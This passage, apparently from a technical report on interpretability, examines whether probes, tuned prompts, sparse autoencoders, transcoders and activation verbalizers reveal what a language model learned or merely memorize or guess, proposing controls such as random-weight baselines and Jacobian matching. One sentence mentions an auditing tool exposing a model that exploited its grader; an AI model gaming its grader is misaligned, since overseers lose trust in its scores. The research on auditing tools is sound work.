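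On ELMo's embedding layer, a multilayer probe scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, so it was more accurate on the task that ELMo could not have learned. The code lengths were 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. On the first layer above the embeddings, they were 96 and 515. Sending the tags without using the activations would take about 5,100 kilobits. Voita and Titov repeated the embedding-layer test with ten probe designs. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the code for the real tags was shorter in all ten.

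A short code shows a strong regularity between activations and labels, but the regularity may come from the input. Voita and Titov therefore compared ELMo with a version whose layers above the embeddings had random weights. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, accuracy on the first of these layers was 97.8% for ELMo and 95.7% for the random version, with code lengths of 192 and 294 kilobits, respectively. Code length separates the two more clearly than accuracy does, though the random version still compresses the labels well.

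Control tasks also depend partly on the target model. Hewitt and Liang reasoned that only the probe could learn the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and on a copy with random weights. It used two kinds of probes and a trained prefix, which is a set of vectors that steers the model toward giving the label as its next token.

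| Tool | GPT-2, real tags (%) | GPT-2, random tags (%) | Random weights, real tags (%) | Random weights, random tags (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained prefix | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Accuracy on the random tags fell sharply for all three tools when GPT-2's weights were random, although neither the trained nor the random network could have learned those tags. A tool has to identify a word before it can look up the label, and GPT-2's learned activations apparently make words easier to identify. Hewitt and Liang's untrained network behaved differently, perhaps because it kept ELMo's trained word embeddings. Selectivity therefore depends on both the tool and the activations, and it may differ for another model.

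The two controls also give conflicting results for the prefix. Its selectivity on GPT-2 is 19.80, the lowest of the three, which suggests that it memorizes most readily. With random weights, it scores barely above the 12.58% from always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns almost nothing by itself. This is probably because the prefix works through the model's own layers, so randomizing them also disables it. Its low score on the random network does not show that it stores little when attached to a trained one.

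### Prompts that learn the answers

The same problem affects prompts that researchers tune to elicit facts. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) distinguishes "learning" from "learning to recall". A tuned prompt might help a model recall a fact from its training, or it might learn from the tuning data how to answer correctly.

Zhong and colleagues tested BERT on LAMA, a benchmark with up to 1,000 facts for each of 41 relations, such as a person's place of birth. BERT has to fill in the blank in a sentence like "Dante was born in ___". It got 31.1% of the facts right with handwritten prompts and 42.2% with AutoPrompt, an earlier method that searches for a string of words to put around the blank. It got 48.6% with Zhong and colleagues' own method, OptiPrompt, which adjusts vectors directly instead of choosing words. If the test measured only facts stored in BERT, the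 better prompts would have uncovered thousands more of them.

Both methods tuned their prompts on 1,000 facts per relation that were not in the benchmark, 800 for fitting and 200 for development. These facts can still help predict benchmark answers about other subjects, because the answers follow patterns. Always giving a relation's most common answer in the tuning data gets 17.3% of the benchmark right without using BERT. A simple classifier that also considers the words in the subject's name gets 24.6%. It gets 62.0% of manufacturers right, because a name like "BMW M Coupe" contains the answer. It also learns that an organization with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

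To find out whether prompts exploit such patterns, Zhong and colleagues tuned them on a copy of BERT with random weights. OptiPrompt got 19.9% of the facts right on a slightly reduced test set, compared with 50.8% with the trained BERT. The random network contained no facts, so the prompt had learned to produce these correct answers from its tuning data. Nearly all of them came from giving the relation's most common answer every time.

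Subtracting 19.9 from 50.8 would not give the share of facts stored in BERT, because BERT may store some of the facts that can be guessed with the prompt, and patterns in the prompt's tuning data may raise the score more when the model is trained. AutoPrompt's results support the second possibility. It got nothing right when all the weights were random. When only the embeddings were random, it gave the right continent for 57.5% of subjects, and all of those correct answers were "Antarctica", the most common answer. With the trained BERT, its prompts for six relations produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time. One of them, for the position a person held, produced "bishop" for every person in the test.

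Zhong and colleagues then split the benchmark into easy and hard facts. They counted a fact as easy if any of three models fitted to the tuning data could predict it: the name-based classifier, a BERT retrained from random embeddings, or a BERT retrained from fully random weights. This gave 10,546 easy facts and 23,493 hard ones.

| Prompt | Easy facts (%) | Hard facts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5 | 24.3 |
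| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt improves on handwritten prompts by 26.7 points on the easy facts and only 2.4 on the hard ones, so most of its advantage probably comes from learning the answers during tuning. OptiPrompt gains 34.1 points on the easy facts and 8.7 on the hard ones. The gain on the hard facts is better evidence that tuning helped BERT recall something, though some of those facts may follow patterns that the three models missed. Not all correct answers on the easy facts come from tuning, since handwritten prompts get 41.5% of those facts right without it.

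Tuning a prompt can also hide knowledge. With a handwritten prompt for the location of the mountain Snowdon, BERT predicted "Wales", which was close, although the benchmark's answer was "Europe". With either AutoPrompt or OptiPrompt, it predicted "Antarctica". Even a small edit to a prompt can bias the predictions. When a paraphrasing method inserted "a" before the blank in a prompt about people's positions, the share of "bishop" predictions rose from 9.5% to 50.9%, although only 27.3% of the people were bishops.

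These prompts learned patterns across many facts, because the tested facts were not in their tuning data. A prompt tuned on the item under test could store that item, as can happen with adversarial prompts for verbatim text. *Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş and colleagues, 2023), a survey of factual probing, lists several remedies for guessing. One benchmark spreads its answers evenly, and another leaves out facts that are easy to guess from names. A third remedy adjusts the outputs so that every candidate answer is equally likely when the prompt names no subject. These remedies make guessing less likely to succeed, but a tuned prompt still needs a control for what it learned.

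### An order of checks

The cheapest checks come first, and each failure has a recognizable form:

1. **Predict without the model.** Fit simple baselines to the tool's fitting data, such as a lookup table or the most common answer. If they score nearly as well as the tool, its score says little about the target.
2. **Split by the unit of lookup.** Keep each word, person or document on one side of the split. If the score falls to the baseline, the tool was probably looking up its answers.
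3. **Randomize the labels.** Tie random labels to the likeliest shortcut and refit the tool on the same activations. If accuracy and code length are about the same as for the real labels, the tool can store enough to explain its result.
4. **Randomize the weights.** If the score survives on a random network, it did not depend on the target's training. If it collapses, a prompt or prefix may still have learned answers that it can produce only through a trained model.
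5. **Change the subject.** Remove the name from a tuned prompt or replace it with another. A prompt that still gives the same answer, like the one that always produced "bishop", is supplying the answer itself.
6. **Remove the item from the model's training.** Compare the target with a version that never trained on the item, using a tool that was not fitted on it either. If the scores match, there is no evidence that the target memorized the item.

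## Checking sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders learn without labels, so researchers cannot test them by shuffling labels, as they can with a probe. These tools may memorize an input rather than a label, by learning a datapoint feature that fires on one training example and produces the output for it. This feature describes the target model correctly if the model has memorized the same example, but otherwise it describes a computation that the model never performs.

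Olah calls this wider problem mechanistic faithfulness. Two sorting algorithms can return the same sorted list through different steps, and a transcoder can likewise match a layer's outputs without computing them as the layer does. A transcoder has to predict each layer's real output separately, which limits how much its computation can differ from the model's. Olah's toy example shows that it can still introduce memorization that the model doesn't have.

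### How a transcoder memorizes a point

The target network replaces every number in its input with its absolute value, using two neurons per number:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. One neuron therefore handles positive values of $x_i$ and the other handles negative values, and neither depends on any other input entry. Olah first fitted a transcoder to inputs whose entries were either zero or random values between −1 and 1, and the transcoder recovered these neurons almost exactly.

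He then made 5% of the inputs identical copies of one point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$. The transcoder learned an extra feature:

$$y \mathrel{+}= p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(w\, p \cdot x - b)$$

The feature fires on $p$ and then outputs $p$, and $w$ and $b$ set how strongly and selectively it fires. The transcoder's ordinary features for the first three numbers had also rotated, so they no longer fired on $p$.

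Suppose $w = 1$ and $b = 2$. At the repeated point, $p \cdot p = 3$, so the feature's strength is $\mathrm{ReLU}(3 - 2) = 1$ and its output is $p$, which is correct because the absolute value of $p$ is $p$. The faithful solution is also correct, but it needs three active features, one for each 1 in the input.

Training penalizes a transcoder for each active feature, so using one feature instead of three lowers the penalty. If the penalty is $\lambda$ per active feature and $p$ makes up a fraction $r$ of the data, this shortcut lowers the average penalty per input by $2\lambda r$. This probably explains why Olah found that the product of repetition and sparsity pressure controls whether datapoint features form. He considers both conditions necessary when the transcoder, rather than the target, memorizes. The shortcut applies too rarely to matter unless $p$ is repeated, and it has no benefit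 if training doesn't include a sparsity penalty.

To measure the effect, he scores each feature $f$ by how much better its output $y_f(p)$ fits the whole point than any one of its three parts:

$$m(f, p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( y_f(p) \cdot \hat{p} \;-\; \max_{j \le 3}\, y_f(p) \cdot e_j \Big)$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is $p$ scaled to length 1, and $e_j$ has a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. For the datapoint feature above, the score is $\sqrt{3} - 1 \approx 0.73$. A faithful feature that outputs $(1, 0, 0, \ldots)$ gets $0.58 - 1$, which ReLU turns into zero. The transcoder's total memorization is the sum of the scores of all its features. Olah calls the measure crude. It also requires knowing the repeated point and the correct features in advance, so it can't be applied directly to a language model.

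### Comparing Jacobians

The transcoder and the target agree at $p$, but they respond differently to small changes. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. On the first three dimensions at $p$, the two Jacobians are

$$J_{\text{target}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{feature}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

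Raising the first number from 1 to 1.1 changes only the first output of the target network, but it raises all three outputs of the datapoint feature. If the target had memorized $p$ with a neuron of the same form, its Jacobian would also be all ones, matching the feature's. Comparing Jacobians can therefore distinguish memorization in the model from memorization added by the transcoder, which comparing outputs at $p$ cannot do.

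Olah proposes adding the difference between the Jacobians to the transcoder's training loss, a method he calls Jacobian matching. For large layers, computing whole Jacobians would cost too much, so he multiplies each by a random vector $v$ and compares the results:

$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}} \rVert_F^2 = K\, \mathbb{E}_v \lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\, v - J_{\text{TC}}\, v \rVert_2^2$$

The left side is the sum of the squared differences between matching entries, and $K$ is a constant that depends on the scale of $v$. In the example, six entries differ by 1, so the left side is 6. If each entry of $v$ is randomly 1 or −1, then $K = 1$. The vector $(1, 1, 1)$ gives 12 and $(1, 1, -1)$ gives 4, and the average over all eight possible vectors is 6.

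In the toy model, this extra loss removed the datapoint feature, although the features for the first three numbers stayed slightly rotated. A transcoder could also reduce the loss without representing the model's computation more faithfully, by using features with large weights and very negative biases. These features are barely active, so they add little to an ordinary sparsity penalty, but they can change the Jacobian a lot. Researchers on adversarial attacks call this gradient masking. Olah used a penalty that comes closer to counting active features, which penalizes barely active ones more heavily.

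A perfect match wouldn't be ideal in a real model either. Olah expects real features to be spread over several neurons that also represent other things. If one feature is spread over ten neurons, the Jacobian should have one large component for that feature and nine small ones for whatever else those neurons represent. A transcoder shouldn't have to reproduce the nine small components.

He asks readers to treat all of this with low confidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey from July, still describes Jacobian matching as a proposed solution. It also says the method forces a transcoder to learn a more similar procedure, but evidence from one toy model is not enough to support that claim.

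*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* compares Jacobians in real language models. Following *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, 2025), it uses the cosine similarity between the two matrices, which is 1 when they match up to scale. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The features that closely matched a single neuron scored about the same on their own, while all the other features together scored only about 0.05.

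Such low scores would be expected if many of the other features were unfaithful, but they don't show that those features are datapoint features. Some may represent common phrases. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it. The feature's strongest activation fell on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, and the neuron's almost never did. Common phrases are repeated data, so the sparsity penalty could favor features for them whether or not the model has any. The paper leaves open how far the model represents them.

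This measure can also mislead when applied to one feature at a time. In Olah's example, the datapoint feature's Jacobian has a cosine similarity of $3 / (3\sqrt{3}) \approx 0.58$ with the target's. A single correct feature, which handles only one of the three numbers, also scores 0.58. The difference appears only in the sum over all active features, where the three correct features together score 1 and the datapoint feature that replaces them still scores 0.58.

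### Good scores from random parts

Researchers often judge SAEs by automated interpretability. A language model reads passages where a feature fires and writes a short description of the feature. A language model then uses only that description to predict where the feature fires in other passages. A high score may not mean that the SAE found something the target model had learned.

But Heap and colleagues often got similar scores from networks with random weights. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and scored 100 features from each SAE. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while in smaller models the random versions scored somewhat lower. As a control, they also fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's usual vector. Scores then fell almost to chance, so not every SAE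 scores well on this test.

The random networks did well because they still give each word a consistent vector. In one of them, the top examples for a feature were all uses of the word "trainers". A language model can easily describe a feature like that, even though the network has learned nothing about trainers. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Only the trained models had features that fired on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions well.

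A feature that fires on a rare surname in a private letter could therefore get an excellent interpretability score on a network that was never trained on the letter. Heap and colleagues conclude that average interpretability scores do not reveal the difference between what SAEs find in trained models and what they find in random ones. They do not conclude that SAEs find nothing more in trained models.

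Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomized parts of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature fires, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction in activation space. The researchers built three restricted versions. One froze the decoder at its random starting directions, and another froze the encoder at its random starting weights. The third, which they call soft-frozen, let training change each decoder direction as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above.

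The SAEs were fitted to 500 million tokens of activations from Gemma 2 2B. Partly frozen SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The table gives three other measures for one SAE design, averaged over three random starts.

| SAE | Variance explained | Concept detection | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
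| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Concept detection measures how accurately the single best feature predicts a concept, such as a text's language. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

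The most striking result is that the soft-frozen SAE edited facts as well as the fully trained one. Activations in this model have 2,304 dimensions, and the SAE had 73,728 features. Korznikov and colleagues calculate a chance below $10^{-315}$ that any feature could reach a given direction. So if the model's own features have specific directions, the soft-frozen SAE is very unlikely to have found them.

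The paper's claim that the restricted SAEs match the trained ones is a little generous. In 30 comparisons across two models, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance every time, and were significantly better at detecting concepts in 21 and at editing in 20. Training improves an SAE, but a good score on these tests is weak evidence that the SAE found the model's features.

Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 directions active at a time. Some directions occurred far more often than others, as in real data. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another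 design recovered 3 of the 3,200. TopK did not keep its advantage on Gemma, where its partly frozen versions again came close to the trained one.

The relevant frequency is how often something appears in the data used to fit the SAE. An SAE may easily miss something that the model memorized if it rarely appears in those data. It may also give a feature to a passage that appears there often, whether or not the model memorized it. This could partly explain why an SAE fitted with fabricated documents exposed the grader-exploiting model when one fitted without them did not.

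All these results are averages over many features, so researchers have to test a suspected feature individually. It could be among the 7–9% that match something real, or one of the trained model's features that a random network would not produce.

### When a transcoder skips steps

An ordinary transcoder imitates one layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads its input at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. Researchers use these tools to trace circuits, the chains of features that lead from a prompt to an answer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that a cross-layer transcoder can represent a calculation of several steps as a lookup.

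One experiment used a small network built to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network's first layer computes the two XORs and its second layer combines them. Both an ordinary transcoder and a cross-layer one reproduced the network's output on all 16 possible inputs, but only the ordinary one kept the second step. The cross-layer transcoder used eight features in the first layer and none in the second. Four of the eight each detected one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote the final answer directly. These four are in effect datapoint features, although the target network stores no list of answers.

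The usual sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because it depends on the combined length of the vectors a feature writes to all layers. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers adds $\sqrt{4} = 2$ to the penalty, while four separate features that each write to one layer would add 4. Once a feature is active, letting it write to later layers adds less to the penalty than activating new features there.

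Ordinary transcoders and a cross-layer transcoder gave different accounts of how Gemma 2 2B recites the MIT License, a standard software license. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The ordinary transcoders showed two groups of features working together, one for present-tense verbs in lists and one for words about selling, which looks like general grammar with a small memorized correction. The cross-layer transcoder showed mostly direct links from features in the first two layers, as if the model had looked up the next word almost entirely from memory.

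Nobody knows the true circuit, so either account could be wrong. However, steering against the verb features made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and it had a similar effect on a license the researchers had made up. The model cannot have memorized that license, so the verb features seem to take part in general grammar. The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to these features.

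While discussing this work, the researchers also mentioned that cross-layer transcoders fail on memorized sequences, which should be the easiest. They had no explanation and gave no figures. If they are right, such a tool could make general computation look memorized and also do badly on text the model has memorized. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a preliminary result from two public cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93.

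### Checking a suspected datapoint feature

Suppose a transcoder has a feature that fires on a private letter and almost nothing else, and that raises the probability of the letter's next words. Researchers should first check how often the letter occurs in the transcoder's fitting data, including near copies. They should search for nearly identical activations as well as repeated text. In a model that reads from left to right, the activations at each word also depend on the words before it, so the same letter after two different emails gives similar but not identical activations.

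If the letter occurs only once, Olah's first condition fails, and the transcoder probably did not create the feature by memorizing the letter. Many copies make such memorization more likely, but how many it takes is unknown. In his toy model, memorization was only marginal at 5% repetition, and a 500-token letter that occurs 100 times makes up just 0.01% of a 500-million-token fitting set. But a real transcoder has many more spare features, so the toy model's threshold probably does not apply to it.

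The next step is to refit the transcoder several times with the duplicates and several times without them, because transcoder features often disappear by chance. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, about 9,800 of 32,000 features had a close match in a second transcoder that differed only in its random start. With a million features, only about 22,000 had a match. If the feature returns only when the duplicates are present, they caused it. The model might still have memorized the letter, since some tools can detect an item only if they have seen it before. If the feature also appears in transcoders fitted without any copy of the letter, memorization by the tool is a poor explanation.

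Comparing Jacobians can help determine whether a transcoder introduced the memorization. Researchers can multiply the layer's Jacobian and the transcoder's by the same random vectors, at words from the letter and from similar texts, and score how closely the results match. A whole transcoder may score only about 0.3 on ordinary text, so a low score on the letter is weak evidence by itself. A score well below those of the similar texts would suggest that the transcoder handles the letter differently from the model.

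This comparison doesn't work for an SAE because an SAE does not imitate a computation. Its sparsity penalty can still favor using one feature instead of three to represent a data point that repeats often. Such a feature would correctly indicate that the activation is present, but it would not show that the model treats that point differently from others. Analysts therefore have to rely on the other checks for SAEs.

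Near copies of the input are a more direct test of the same thing. The table continues the example from Olah's toy model, with $w = 1$ and $b = 2$, and shows the first three numbers.

| Input | Target's output | Datapoint feature's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0.5) | (1, 1, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, −1) | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

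Other features may compensate, so researchers should compare the whole transcoder's output with the layer's. To test whether the transcoder has memorized the letter, they could change a name or a date in it, or cut off its opening. If the transcoder's error rises sharply on these versions but not on similarly edited versions of other texts, the transcoder has probably stored the letter as a special case.

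An auditor could also shorten the opening of a memorized passage until the model stops reciting it, and check whether the suspected feature switches off at the same point. If the feature keeps firing at full strength after the recitation stops, it does not control the recitation by itself. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, gave GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model, the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages from its training data. The model reproduced the next 50 tokens perfectly for 4,047 of about 16 million passages. They then shortened each opening until the model diverged from the original text. In one case, it began to describe where an Olympic athlete was born instead of continuing the article's list of references.

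The last check is to intervene in the original model. Ablating a feature (switching it off) inside the transcoder shows only what the transcoder depends on. Researchers need to find the neurons or connections in the original model that correspond to the feature, ablate them, and see whether the model still recites the letter. This is simple when the feature closely matches a neuron, but if it matches none, they can search the model's connections without using the transcoder.

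Lasy and colleagues searched for memorization circuits by swapping activations between prompts that were about to lead to memorized text and similar prompts that were not. They found circuits that used at most 5% of the model's connections and reproduced at least 85% of the effect. The circuits that could start a recitation could also continue it, but other circuits could only continue it. An ablation test should therefore cover the middle of the letter as well as its first recited word.

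The ablation test also needs a control, because the ablated part of the model might support recitation in general rather than store the letter. The circuits that prevented recitation of Wikipedia text, for example, also worked on computer code, emails and web pages. Researchers can check whether the model still recites other memorized passages after the ablation, and whether ablating the same number of random neurons has the same effect. If the ablation stops the model from reciting the letter but not other passages, the evidence that the ablated part stored the letter is much stronger. If the model recites the letter as well as before, the feature may be an artifact of the transcoder, or the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

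### Trying the checks on known neurons

In most language models, no one knows the correct features, so it is hard to tell how often these checks give the right answer. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) partly addresses this by training small language models on simple children's stories and allowing only a few neurons to be active in each layer for each token (8 of 8,192 in the main model). Each layer's output in the main model is then exactly a sum of eight known vectors, which is the kind of decomposition that SAEs and transcoders are meant to produce. The neurons are also easier to interpret than those of an ordinary model that predicted text equally well, scoring 0.866 on automated interpretability compared with 0.605.

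They fitted an SAE and a transcoder to the middle layer of this model, giving each tool the right number of features and the right number of active ones. They then matched each neuron to the learned feature with the most similar output vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder's reconstruction error was also lower, at 0.01 compared with 0.038. The transcoder did better in every other setting they tried, including different numbers of active features.

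This favors transcoders for studying what a layer computes. But 0.709 is well below 1, even though the transcoder had the same form as the layer and almost no error. A feature that resembles no known neuron could therefore come from either ordinary imprecision or memorization.

The model could serve as a test for datapoint features, though its creators did not use it for that. A researcher could plant 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 copies of an invented story in a transcoder's fitting data. A feature would be memorization by the tool if it fires only on that story, appears only when there are many copies, and matches no neuron. The researcher could then see how many copies it takes for such features to appear, and whether the Jacobian and near-copy checks detect them.

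The reverse test would train the model further on another invented story until the model could recite it, then fit transcoders to data without that story. This would measure how often the transcoders miss a story the model has memorized. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina released all 35 of their models, with checkpoints from every tenth of training, so the first test requires fitting only the transcoders. The models have five layers and have learned little beyond children's stories, so a check that works on them would still need testing on larger models. A check that fails on them deserves little trust on larger ones.

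## Checking language models that describe activations

A verbalizer is a language model that describes another model's activations in ordinary sentences, so a researcher can ask it directly what the other model has learned. But the verbalizer has also learned facts from its own training. Suppose a target model processes the text "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and a verbalizer that receives its activations outputs that this person comes from Pakistan. The target may have learned this fact in training, or the verbalizer may have recovered the name from the activations and guessed the country from the name alone.

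Li and colleagues ask whether verbalizers convey privileged information, which they define as information that a researcher can get by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting it. They use the term more loosely in their experiments, since their target models can state many of the facts in question when prompted. The experiments test whether the verbalizer's answer draws on the target's knowledge or only on the input text and the verbalizer's own knowledge.

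### How verbalizers work

Patchscopes needs no training when the verbalizer is a copy of the target. The researcher records the target's activation at the last token of its input and gives the verbalizer a prompt such as "The official currency of x". The researcher then replaces the verbalizer's activation at x with the recorded one, and the verbalizer completes the sentence. Li and colleagues repeat this for each of the verbalizer's layers, which gives 32 outputs for Llama 3. They count it as a success if any output contains the correct answer.

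Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) first trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations, using questions whose answers are known. The researcher then takes the target model's activations for every input token at one layer, inserts them into the verbalizer's first layer, and gets a single answer.

Activation oracles also learn to answer questions, but from a wider mix of tasks. The training set has about one million examples, according to Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model*. The oracle and the target are the same chat model with different adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens, and at each one the researcher adds the direction of a target activation $h$ to the oracle's own activation $r$:

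$$\tilde{r} = r + s\,\lVert r \rVert\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

The strength $s$ is usually 1, which makes the added vector as long as the oracle's own.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) receive no question. A verbalizer describes an activation in a few short paragraphs, and a reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both start as copies of the target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train them on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then use reinforcement learning to reward descriptions that bring the rebuilt activation $\hat{h}$ closer to the real one. They measure progress by the fraction of variance explained:

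$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Training on the summaries brings an NLA's score to about 0.3 or 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

All four methods rely on a pretrained language model, which may be able to give the answer without any activations. NLAs also learn from the guesses of a third model, Opus, which was prompted to write summaries by imagining what a language model would be thinking as it read the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

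### Answering without the activations

Li and colleagues began with a benchmark from earlier work on verbalizers. It has six kinds of questions, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. The target reads a short text about the subject, and the verbalizer answers from the activations. As a baseline, they gave the text and the question directly to an ordinary copy of the model, without activations. They counted an output as right if the correct answer appeared in its first 20 tokens.

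| Method | Llama 3, average | Ministral, average |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

LIT beat the text-only baseline on some topics. With Llama 3, it scored 0.84 on athletes' sports, and the baseline scored 0.76. Part of that advantage may be because LIT has learned to answer briefly, while an ordinary chat model may use up its 20 tokens before reaching the answer.

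The tie means that this benchmark cannot distinguish a verbalizer that reads the target's knowledge from one that reads only the target's input. It doesn't show that LIT ignored the activations, which were its only access to the text. The Patchscopes scores are also unstable. When the researchers ran the Llama 3 evaluation in a different order, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

The activations preserve the input text almost intact. Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct inputs from activations. When it was given the activations of every token at layer 15, its output scored 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap. An ordinary Llama 3 given only these reconstructions averaged 0.64 on the whole benchmark, so recovering the text would have been enough to match LIT.

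Reconstructions from a single activation scored at most 13, but they could still preserve the topic and sentence structure while getting a name wrong. For example, "After moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

### People who do not exist

To separate the target model's knowledge from the verbalizer's, Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a set of about 36,000 biographies and interviews of 72 invented people. Each person has a country and a favorite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. In the original version, these attributes fit the person's name. The shuffled version reassigns them, and the fantasy version invents both the names and the attributes. The researchers fine-tuned a target model on each version, gave it the input "My name is" followed by a name, and used verbalizers that had not been trained on any version to describe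 its activations. The table shows accuracy on countries.

| Version | Example | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mohammad Aziz, from Pakistan, likes cricket | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz, from France, likes skiing | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna, from Veloria, likes Zephyrball | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The shuffled version shows that LIT mostly infers the country from the name, so its 0.72 on the original version is not good evidence of privileged information, even though it is twice the text-only score. Given activations from the target that had learned the shuffled facts, LIT output the country from the original version 94% of the time, although that target had never trained on those pairings.

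The scores of zero on the fantasy version are harder to interpret. The target had learned the facts, since it scored 0.86 on countries when the researchers prompted it with a name followed by "is from". They conclude that verbalizers may be limited to their own world knowledge. But the activations may not have contained the country, because the target had processed only a name and nothing in the input yet required the country.

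In the decisive test, Li and colleagues trained only the verbalizer, not the target, on the invented people. They made a larger fantasy dataset for this test, with 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute. If the verbalizer were faithfully translating the target's activations, it should have scored zero, but it scored between 0.12 and 0.50, depending on the method and the attribute. The averages below cover all six attributes. The target-only scores come from the smaller dataset, which had more possible answers.

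| Which had trained on the people | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Verbalizer only | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Target only | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Training the target on these people too did not raise the score. So an auditor who saw only the first row would have credited the target with knowledge that made no measurable difference to the score.

### Memory or guessing

Li and colleagues take the verbalizer-only scores as evidence that the verbalizer's answers come from its own knowledge of each person. Some of the answers could instead be guesses. With ten equally common labels, random guessing gets 10% right, and if some labels are more common than others, always giving the most common one does better. Patchscopes also has 32 chances to name the right label, so if its outputs name four different labels out of ten, it will score about 0.40 without any information about the person.

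To control for these extra chances, Li and colleagues prompted a text-only model on the shuffled dataset as many times as Patchscopes produces outputs, again giving credit for a hit in any output. The model scored 0.19 on both sports and board games, not far below the 0.24 and 0.27 that Patchscopes scored with activations. The verbalizer-only test has no such control.

The people tested may also differ between the first two rows. When both models had trained on the dataset, the scores came from 40 people the verbalizer had not seen. The verbalizer-only test appears to use people it had seen. Before the verbalizer learned to verbalize, it named 93% of these people's foods and 97% of their sports when prompted directly. If it still recalled individual people, it should have scored far higher on them than on people it had not seen, but LIT scored only 0.45 on foods and 0.26 on sports. Guessing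 from a memorized list of labels could explain much of both rows.

Even so, the verbalizer must at least have memorized the list of invented foods, since the target had never seen their names. It may also have remembered who liked which food, but this is less certain. Giving the verbalizer activations from a different person would help settle this, because its score would fall if it was recalling individuals and stay about the same if it was guessing.

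### Reading a secret word

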